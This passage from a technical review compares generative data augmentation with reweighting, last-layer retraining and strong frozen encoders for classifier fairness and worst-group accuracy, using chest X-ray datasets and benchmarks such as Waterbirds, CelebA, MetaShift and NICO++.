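| ChestX-ray14, Bethesda | 47,075 | 66.1 (65.4–66.8) | 70.2 | 69.6 | 72.6 (72.0–73.3) |
| PadChest, Alicante | 59,036 | 72.1 (71.3–72.9) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 78.1 (77.3–78.9) |
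| VinDr-CXR, Hanoi | 3,000 | 64.1 (61.7–66.3) | 63.5 | 64.1 | 68.3 (66.2–70.4) |

Mixing real and synthetic images added 1.9 points on average, and pretraining on the synthetic images added 4.5. (The abstract's "6.5% accuracy increase" is the relative change in AUROC.) Pretraining beat mixing on every dataset except CheXpert, where the two tied. It also beat mixing in Qraitem and colleagues' experiments.

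Unlike the pathology generator in the Google DeepMind study, RoentGen-v2 trained on the same medical images as the baseline classifier, although it also used the text of the reports and what Stable Diffusion had learned in pretraining. But the baseline was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so the comparison also measures the benefit of pretraining on X-rays of any kind. MIMIC-CXR contains about 300,000 more images, which the researchers excluded for reasons such as a different view or missing patient details. Pretraining on those would have been a good control.

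### Narrower gaps and small groups

Moroianu and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by sex and race, and separately into eight by sex and age. They measured the AUROC gap between the best and worst group, and an underdiagnosis gap, which compares how often the classifier wrongly labels sick patients in each group as having no finding. The table gives both gaps in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% interval.

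| Groups | Test set | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, pretrained | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sex and race | MIMIC-CXR | 14.9 ± 3.9 | 14.9 ± 4.4 | 26.0 ± 4.7 | 21.0 ± 3.1 |
| | CheXpert | 5.1 ± 2.4 | 3.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 2.7 | 9.9 ± 2.3 |
| sex and age | MIMIC-CXR | 11.0 ± 2.7 | 10.4 ± 2.0 | 61.4 ± 5.4 | 51.9 ± 6.0 |
| | CheXpert | 11.4 ± 1.9 | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 43.4 ± 1.9 | 34.6 ± 2.1 |
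| | ChestX-ray14 | 21.0 ± 4.6 | 16.8 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 7.4 | 26.9 ± 5.6 |
| | PadChest | 29.5 ± 3.6 | 31.5 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 2.3 | 49.0 ± 3.1 |

Assuming the two models' errors are independent, only one AUROC gap, for sex and age on CheXpert, fell by more than two standard errors. The intervals are wide because some groups are tiny. An earlier preprint of the study lists 166 images of Asian women in the MIMIC-CXR test set, and at that set's overall rate, about four of them would show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). ChestX-ray14 has 163 images of women over 80, and at its overall rate of 0.4%, fewer than one would show fluid in the lungs.

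The worst groups still seem to have improved. Pretraining raised AUROC in every group on every test set that included patient details, except for Asian women on MIMIC-CXR, where the change was not significant. On PadChest, the average rose by 6 points while the age gap widened by 2, so the worst group probably gained between 4 and 6 points.

The underdiagnosis gap fell by 19% on average, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold for declaring a patient healthy. If a classifier misses 60% of sick patients in one group and 20% in another, a stricter threshold that cuts both rates by a quarter narrows the gap from 40 points to 30, even though the classifier is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Something similar may have happened on CheXpert, where pretraining did not significantly change AUROC for the "no finding" label but both underdiagnosis gaps fell by about a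 fifth. The rate of false alarms among healthy patients would help to determine whether it did.

### The 2026 study: balanced diseases, mostly unspecified patients

Rehman and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CheXpert with LoRA, using a template to turn the dataset's labels into captions such as "Chest X-ray of a patient showing pneumonia". They generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each disease label, and don't describe any filtering of failed images. Only about 10% of the images have demographic details, so the set is balanced much more by disease than by patient demographics.

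The paper compares seven classifiers trained on real images from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, on synthetic images, or on both. Adding synthetic images to the real ones raised AUROC by an average of 2.8 points on CheXpert, 3.2 on MIMIC-CXR and 4.1 on ChestX-ray14. The classifiers trained on real images were tested only on images from hospitals represented in their training data. The paper describes bootstrap intervals but doesn't include them in its results table.

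Training on synthetic images alone also beat training on real ones by about 2 points on each real test set. This is surprising because the generator had learned only from CheXpert, while the real training set covered all three collections. In Moroianu and colleagues' study, training on synthetic images alone did 1.6 points worse than training on real ones on test images from the hospital that supplied the generator's training data.

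The main evidence on fairness compares different classifiers instead of the same classifier trained with and without synthetic images. This table gives worst-group AUROC, with the gap in brackets. The first row is a classifier trained with synthetic images, and the others are comparison models.

| Classifier | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-CLIP with synthetic images | 89.2 (1.1) | 88.8 (1.4) | 88.8 (1.7) |
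| MedCLIP | 93.2 (2.8) | 90.4 (5.4) | 90.2 (5.7) |
| CheXNet | 92.0 (3.1) | 89.3 (7.1) | 89.5 (5.3) |
| CheXAgent | 77.1 (2.1) | 78.7 (1.8) | 78.2 (1.6) |

CXR-CLIP has much smaller gaps than MedCLIP and CheXNet, but both of them have higher worst-group scores on all three attributes. MedCLIP's worst racial group even scores slightly higher than CXR-CLIP's best, which is at 90.2. (The gaps here come from the subgroup scores. The paper prints 3.5 for MedCLIP's age gap, which does not match them.)

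In a supplementary experiment that did keep the classifier fixed, CXR-CLIP's AUROC rose from 91.1 to 93.2 and its racial gap fell from 6.2 points to 1.0 as the share of synthetic training images increased from 0% to 100%. If those figures are right, the worst racial group gained between 2 and 7 points. However, the same network trained only on synthetic images scored at most 87.2 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

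Rehman and colleagues included two earlier fairness methods among their seven classifiers. Synthetic images raised the AUROC of both by about 3 points on CheXpert, roughly as much as for the other classifiers, but the paper does not list the gaps between groups for these two methods after the images were added.

### Fairness methods without a generator

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of 11 algorithms on ten medical image datasets, suggests how the missing baselines might have performed. It found that methods for reducing bias did not significantly improve fairness over ERM on either familiar data or data from new sources, but the rule for model selection did have a significant effect. *FairMedFM* (2024) extends this kind of benchmark to 20 pretrained foundation models and 17 datasets.

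Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, paid particular attention to tuning ERM. Of the ERM models they trained, they kept the one with the smallest distance

$$\sqrt{\sum_a (u_a-s_a)^2},$$

where s_a is the model's accuracy on patient group a and u_a is the best accuracy any of the models reached on that group. This rule uses group labels for model selection, so ERM has the same advantage there as the methods it competes with. The other methods included resampling, Group DRO and DFR, and two of the seven datasets were skin photographs. Most methods designed for fairness did not significantly outperform the tuned ERM model once accuracy was taken into account. A composite form of ordinary data augmentation did so consistently.

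Resampling also helped little on chest X-rays. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on ChestX-ray14, including balanced sampling, and finds no significant difference among them in how much AUROC varies between patient groups (p = 0.32). Balanced sampling had about the same worst-group AUROC as ordinary training.

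Yang and colleagues obtained a very different result on CheXpert. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over 11 pretrained networks, was 47.2% with ERM and 71.5% with DFR. Without patient-group labels, DFR could balance only the classes, but it did just as well (72.1%). The gain therefore seems to come from correcting for a rare class, which moves the decision threshold. This kind of correction would hardly affect AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

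Refitting only the final classifier may still be useful in radiology. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaces a DenseNet's last layer with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Combined with weighted sampling and other remedies, this gave better accuracy and fairness than retraining the whole network with the same remedies.

These benchmarks suggest that reweighting would not have matched the 4.5-point AUROC gain from synthetic pretraining. But the underdiagnosis gap depends on the threshold, so class balancing or a different threshold might have narrowed it just as much without a generator.

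### Balanced groups or more images?

Neither X-ray study pretrained a classifier on an equally large synthetic set with the original mix of patients. Moroianu and colleagues' results on MIMIC-CXR suggest that balance was not the main cause of their gain. A gain from balance should have been largest for rare groups and narrowed the racial gap, but average AUROC rose by 2.6 points while the gap stayed at 14.9.

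Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, pretrained on synthetic X-rays without balancing patient groups. They prompted their generator, ChexGen, with summaries from MIMIC-CXR reports and made five times as many synthetic images as real ones. AUROC on MIMIC-CXR rose from 78.1 to 81.8, a larger gain than Moroianu and colleagues obtained on that hospital's images with balanced groups. But ChexGen was trained on 960,000 X-rays, so part of the gain may come from that extra data.

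In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues generated images only for under-represented groups, until each matched the largest group. One can recover the best group's F1 score by adding the reported gap to the worst group's score:

| Grouping | Worst group, before | After | Gain | Best group, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sex | 33.8 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 4.0 |
| race | 32.1 | 39.4 | 7.3 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 5.6 |
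| age | 36.3 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 4.5 |

The best-scoring group gained about four-fifths as much as the worst-scoring group. White patients had the highest scores before augmentation and were the largest racial group, so they should have received no extra images in that experiment. Most of the improvement therefore looks like a general benefit of more training data, with a smaller part specific to the groups that received extra images.

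Other X-ray experiments also show gains from enlarging the training set. In *Synthetically enhanced* (Khosravi, Li and colleagues, 2024), adding ten synthetic images for every real one raised AUROC on CheXpert from 78.2 to 80.4. *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2024) reports that synthetic images raised a pneumonia classifier's F1 score from 9.5 to 27.6 with a tenth of the real data, but only from 32.6 to 34.4 with all of it.

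By contrast, the most direct test of balance, which used chest CT scans, favoured balanced synthetic data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, pretrained COVID-19 classifiers on one of two synthetic sets. One had 40,000 image slices spread evenly over sex, age group and diagnosis, and the other had 58,499 with the same mix as the real training data. Classifiers pretrained on the smaller, balanced set scored about 0.12 higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification), however much real data was used afterwards.

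The smaller set also balanced the diagnosis, so this result does not isolate the effect of balancing patients. Diagnosis was also the attribute that the set controlled best. Separate classifiers had an AUROC above 99 for diagnosis. Their predictions matched the intended sex in about 85% of generated slices, but the intended age group in only 33% to 37%, where guessing among the five groups would give 20%.

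Balanced pretraining followed by fine-tuning on only 585 real slices reached a worst-group coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.17 for training on all 58,499 real slices and 0.20 for training on a balanced subset of them. But Ibrahim and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator on another 62,829 real slices, and their description of the data indicates that they used those same slices as the test set. The synthetic images may therefore have passed on information about the test patients, which would give classifiers trained on either synthetic set an advantage over those trained only on real data.

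A cleaner test on X-rays could use the synthetic dataset that Moroianu and colleagues have already released, with no new images. The dataset contains 155,728 images of White patients, enough to draw a set of about 230,000 images with MIMIC-CXR's original racial mix. Pretraining one classifier on that set and another on 230,000 balanced images would measure the effect of racial balance with the generator and the number of images held fixed.

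## The gains compared at equal labels, tuning and outside data

Most of the medical studies lack a reweighting baseline, so a comparison at equal labels can only use Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and the foxes and wolves from NICO++. On these datasets, the best scores with and without a generator usually differ by no more than sampling error when both methods use the same group labels. Generation has a large lead only where rare images are almost or entirely missing. When group labels are available, a last layer trained on top of a stronger pretrained encoder can also match the best generative scores on Waterbirds and CelebA.

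### The best scores at each level of group labels

The table below compares the best generative score at each level of labelling with the best score from an alternative that uses the same labels or fewer. Alternatives with fewer labels are included because a method that has group labels for the training images can always ignore them. "Validation" covers methods that use validation labels to choose settings, refit the last layer, or both.

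Luo and colleagues compare SAGE with label-free methods but leave out two strong ones, EVaLS and class-balanced last-layer retraining. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes the second as refitting the last layer on held-out images balanced across classes instead of groups. Yang and colleagues' label-free DFR runs effectively use this method and scored 89.0% on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues' table also lists Correct-N-Contrast, a 2022 contrastive method that uses group labels only for model selection, at 88.8% on CelebA.

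| Dataset | Group labels | Best with generated images | Best without | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | training and validation | 92.8 (ASPIRE with Group DRO) | 92.9 (DFR) | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| | validation | 93.0 (DDB) | 92.9 (DFR) | +0.1 | 1.4 |
| | none | 89.5 (SAGE) | 89.0 (class-balanced retraining) | +0.5 | 1.7 |
| CelebA | training and validation | 90.1 (ASPIRE with Group DRO) | 91.4 (SCER) | −1.3 | 3.1 |
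| | validation | 85.8 (DDB) | 88.8 (Correct-N-Contrast) | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| | none | 85.7 (SAGE) | 85.3 (EVaLS) | +0.4 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | training and validation | 81.7 (Yadav and colleagues) | 78.3 (DaC) | +3.4 | 4.0 |
| | validation | 81.2 (DDB) | 78.3 (DaC) | +2.9 | 4.0 |
| | none | 79.1 (SAGE) | 67.9 (real images balanced by cluster) | +11.2 | 4.4 |
| NICO++ | training and validation | 87.4 (Yadav and colleagues) | 87.3 (DFR) | +0.1 | 4.4 |
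| | validation | 80.9 (DDB, rerun) | 87.3 (DFR) | −6.4 | 4.8 |

The standard errors assume that the two methods' mistakes are independent and that the worst group is the usual one (on NICO++, the smallest group). Ten of the eleven differences are smaller than 1.5 standard errors, and some favor one method and some the other.

The exception is MetaShift without group labels, where SAGE leads by 11.2 points over Luo and colleagues' own control, which refits the last layer on real training images balanced by cluster. But every MetaShift validation image shows a shelf, so the validation groups are the same as the two classes, and DaC and DFR need only the labels "cat" and "dog" to use that set. If DaC counts as label-free on MetaShift, SAGE's lead shrinks to 0.8 points. SAGE's main advantage is that it works without the 81 shelf photographs, which matters when no pictures are available from the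 place where the classifier will be used.

Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If four equally good methods each had an independent standard error of 2.4 points on CelebA, the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 2.5 points on average. The methods share their test images, so the true inflation is smaller, but it probably favours methods without a generator, because there are more of them to pick from. On CelebA with training labels, however, the result for those methods does not depend on a single lucky score, since Park and colleagues list two other recent methods, PDE (91.0%) and ElRep (91.4%), level with their own SCER.

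Some choices behind the table could shift individual rows:

- Yadav and colleagues' lower scores for DDB would remove its leads on Waterbirds and MetaShift.
- SELF scores 93.0% on Waterbirds in Basu and colleagues' table but 91.6% in Ghaznavi and colleagues' work, so the table uses DFR's steadier 92.9%.
- Background swapping scored 93.1% on Waterbirds without group labels, ahead of SAGE. The table omits it because its users must know that the background misleads and must mark several hundred birds by hand.

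The Waterbirds rows may also understate real differences, because some of the dataset's labels are incorrect. Even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on those images, which narrows the measured gaps between high-scoring methods.

### Tuning after the labels match

Methods that use the same labels may still be tuned unequally. Luo et al. and Parast et al. quote most of their baseline scores from earlier papers, so those scores reflect tuning by each method's own developers. They are usually higher than scores from a rerun. For example, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer with extra weight on images for which the ERM network gave the correct class a low probability. Its published score on Waterbirds is 90.4%, but it scored 78.6% when Roder and Schweighofer reran it.

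*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports an even lower result. Its AFR runs with a ResNet-50 scored 68.6% on Waterbirds and 43.4% on CelebA, where the published figure is 82.0%. At the default setting, AFR on CelebA labelled about 86% of people blond when only about 15% were.Sweeping four settings and picking the best on the evaluation images themselves still gave only 42.7%. A generative method compared with this rerun would appear to gain 40 points, nearly all because the baseline failed.

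Tuning also differs among the new methods. For DDB, Parast and colleagues chose from up to 1,100 combinations of settings, whereas DFR has one main setting, the strength of its penalty. A larger search helps only if validation accuracy separates good settings from bad ones. With 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, the standard error is 2.2 points at 93% accuracy, so many of DDB's settings were probably indistinguishable.

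SAGE and EVaLS offer the cleanest comparison on tuning, because Luo and colleagues fixed SAGE's settings in advance and Ghaznavi and colleagues chose those of EVaLS without group labels. The two methods' worst-group accuracies differ by 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA.

### Outside data without a generator

The generators in the table were trained on very large collections of captioned images, while the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs. Supporting tools such as segmentation models and CLIP add more outside data.

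Luo and colleagues could have used some of this knowledge much more directly by fitting a classifier to CLIP's vectors, which SAGE uses only for clustering. Fitting a classifier would take far less time than fine-tuning a generator.

Octadion and colleagues tested this kind of classifier. They mainly study prediction sets, which list the classes an image might plausibly belong to, but they also report worst-group accuracy for four frozen encoders. One is DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels or captions. They fitted a last layer on each encoder's features with ERM and four robust methods, including DFR and a version of Group DRO restricted to that layer. The table gives the best result for each encoder.

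| Frozen encoder | Pretraining | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | images with captions | 83.8 | 90.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | images alone | 94.9 | 84.6 |
| For comparison: best generative method with a ResNet-50 | | 93.0 | 90.1 |

DFR on DINOv2 features scored 1.9 points higher than the best generative method on Waterbirds, and last-layer Group DRO on CLIP features scored 0.4 points higher on CelebA. Both leads are within 1.5 standard errors. With group labels and the right encoder, these methods do about as well as the best generative methods and need no generated images.

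These scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Octadion and colleagues measured accuracy on a pooled evaluation set, and the best method for each encoder is the one that scored highest on that same set. The sizes and group proportions they report match the standard validation and test images combined. If they used those images for evaluation, the training data for the Waterbirds last layer had only 56 images of waterbirds on land, all from the training set, and not the 133 in the validation set. That would make the DINOv2 score more impressive.

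The best encoder also depends on the task. DINOv2 was the best of the four on Waterbirds but the worst on CelebA, where it scored 5.5 points below the best generative method. Choosing an encoder is another form of model selection, and choosing well requires group labels or some other indication of performance on the rare groups.

The share of the gain that comes from outside data is harder to determine. In the study, DINOv2 beats the ResNet-50 by 13.7 points on Waterbirds, and CLIP beats it by 5.4 on CelebA. But the researchers trained their ResNet-50 in a deliberately simple way, and its DFR score on Waterbirds is 11.7 points below the published one. Compared with published DFR scores, the gains are only 2.0 points on Waterbirds and 2.2 on CelebA. The ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, also beats the ResNet-50, by 6.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA. Some of the improvement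 therefore comes from the type of network or its training, not from a larger collection of images.

DINOv2 succeeds even though its features retain information about the background. A simple classifier could use them to tell land from water with an AUROC of 96.1. Its success depends on how the last layer uses the features, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

### Strong encoders without group labels

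The DINOv2 encoder alone, with an ordinary ERM last layer, reached a worst-group accuracy of about 84% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.5% for SAGE. On CelebA it reached 20.3%, compared with 85.7% for SAGE and 41.6% for the ResNet-50. With a broadly pretrained encoder, a last layer can still use the shortcut if the shortcut predicts the labels in its training data.

General-purpose models can have the same weakness even without training on the benchmark. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on the Waterbirds test images without further training. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group, and SAM 3, a recent segmentation model, scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background. Part of the problem may be that "waterbird" is an unusual category name, since CLIP's overall accuracy was only 60.0%. But Stable Diffusion also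 tends to put water behind waterbirds when prompted for land, which suggests that web images contain a similar association to the benchmark's.

The fairest comparison for SAGE would be a label-free retraining method such as EVaLS on CLIP or DINOv2 features. Like SAGE, it would use broad outside data and no group labels, but it would not use a generator. Octadion and colleagues included no such method that worked on CelebA. The closest was AFR, which forms no groups in training, and it failed on CelebA with all four encoders.

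A second useful experiment would fit a last layer to DINOv2 features twice, once on real images alone and once with generated images added. All the generative methods in the main table train a ResNet-50, so their gains combine the value of the new images with the knowledge that went into making them. If generated images still helped a DINOv2 classifier, the benefit would be harder to attribute to the ResNet-50's weak pretraining.

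### Computing cost

Using outside data during training takes far more compute with a generator than with a frozen encoder, because a diffusion model needs many steps for each image while the encoder processes each real image once. The 17 GPU-hours that SAGE's generator takes on Waterbirds would be enough to refit DFR about 250 times, which would allow a thorough search of its settings or averaging over many balanced subsets.

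Methods that edit every image also have to generate more images for larger datasets. Yadav and colleagues' procedure generated about 19,000 images for Waterbirds and would have to generate 651,080 for CelebA.

Basu and colleagues compared the accuracy their four generators gave, averaged over three datasets and two bias ratios. Direct prompting gave 71.3%, LoRA 72.8%, DreamBooth 76.2% and clustered DreamBooth 79.1%. Clustered DreamBooth's 2.9-point gain over DreamBooth required 3 to 20 times as many models.

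A generator does have one computational advantage, since it isn't needed after training. The finished classifier is still a ResNet-50, while one built on DINOv2's ViT-B/14 takes several times as much computation per image. For a camera or phone that classifies millions of pictures, the saving could outweigh 17 GPU-hours of preparation.

### How many rare images exist

The results differ most clearly by how many rare images the training set contains. Generation has no reliable lead on the original training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA. But in Basu and colleagues' tests at a bias ratio of 99.9%, the best generative variant beat the best of ERM, Group DRO and SELF by 55.2 points on Waterbirds, 36.2 on CelebA and 36.8 on UTKFace. These leads are too large to be sampling error, although poorly trained baselines probably account for part of them.

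Qraitem and colleagues found clear gains for Group DRO and DFR only at bias ratios of 99% and above, so the change seems to come between 97% and 99%. On Waterbirds, those ratios would leave about 33 and 11 images of waterbirds on land. The threshold may differ on other datasets, since nobody has varied the number of rare images while holding the ratio fixed.

Outside data could also explain much of the lead at the extreme ratio. Qwen3-VL scores 70.6% on Waterbirds regardless of the training set. That is 41.6 points above ERM, the best baseline in Basu and colleagues' test at 29.0%, and covers three-quarters of the 55-point gap without any generated images. The remaining 13.6 points are better evidence for generation, though a DINOv2 classifier might reduce them further.

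Ordinary augmentation does not make up for rare groups that are missing altogether. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiment without those groups, heavy augmentation with mixed images and changed colours lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. An earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which uses an outline of every bird to erase and refill parts of the image, reached 79.1%, second only to background swapping. The gains came from putting familiar birds in front of backgrounds they don't usually appear against, which doesn't require a text-to-image model.

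### Whether the test context appears in training

When the test context is new, the results tend to favour generative augmentation on MetaShift but not on NICO++. The MetaShift leads over DaC are within sampling error. On NICO++, one generative method ties with DFR and the other trails it. The two datasets pose similar problems, so the results may differ by chance, or because the context only weakly predicts the class in the NICO++ training set.

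The much larger gains on sketches and cartoons were improvements over ERM in average accuracy, mostly with prompts that named the test style. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor the MetaShift researchers compared generation with DFR or Group DRO on a stronger encoder. A network that had already seen many sketches might gain less from generated ones.

### Whether group labels are available

On Waterbirds and CelebA, group labels improve worst-group accuracy more than a generator does. Going from no group labels to group labels on the validation set raises the best score without generation by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.5 on CelebA. Adding a generator while keeping the same level of labels changes the best score by between −3.0 and +0.5 points.

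A strong encoder may also reduce the number of images that people need to label. Octadion and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the spurious attribute from each encoder's features, and its AUROC was between 94.5 and 99.9 on the two datasets. They used labels for the training images, but if a few hundred labelled images were enough, the regression could label the rest and DFR could use those labels.

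This works only for a shortcut that somebody has already identified. For unknown shortcuts, the choice is between methods like SAGE and EVaLS, which perform almost equally well on the standard benchmarks, each of which has one well-known shortcut. Both teams also tested their methods on data with several shortcuts, but neither team ran the other's method on its own data.
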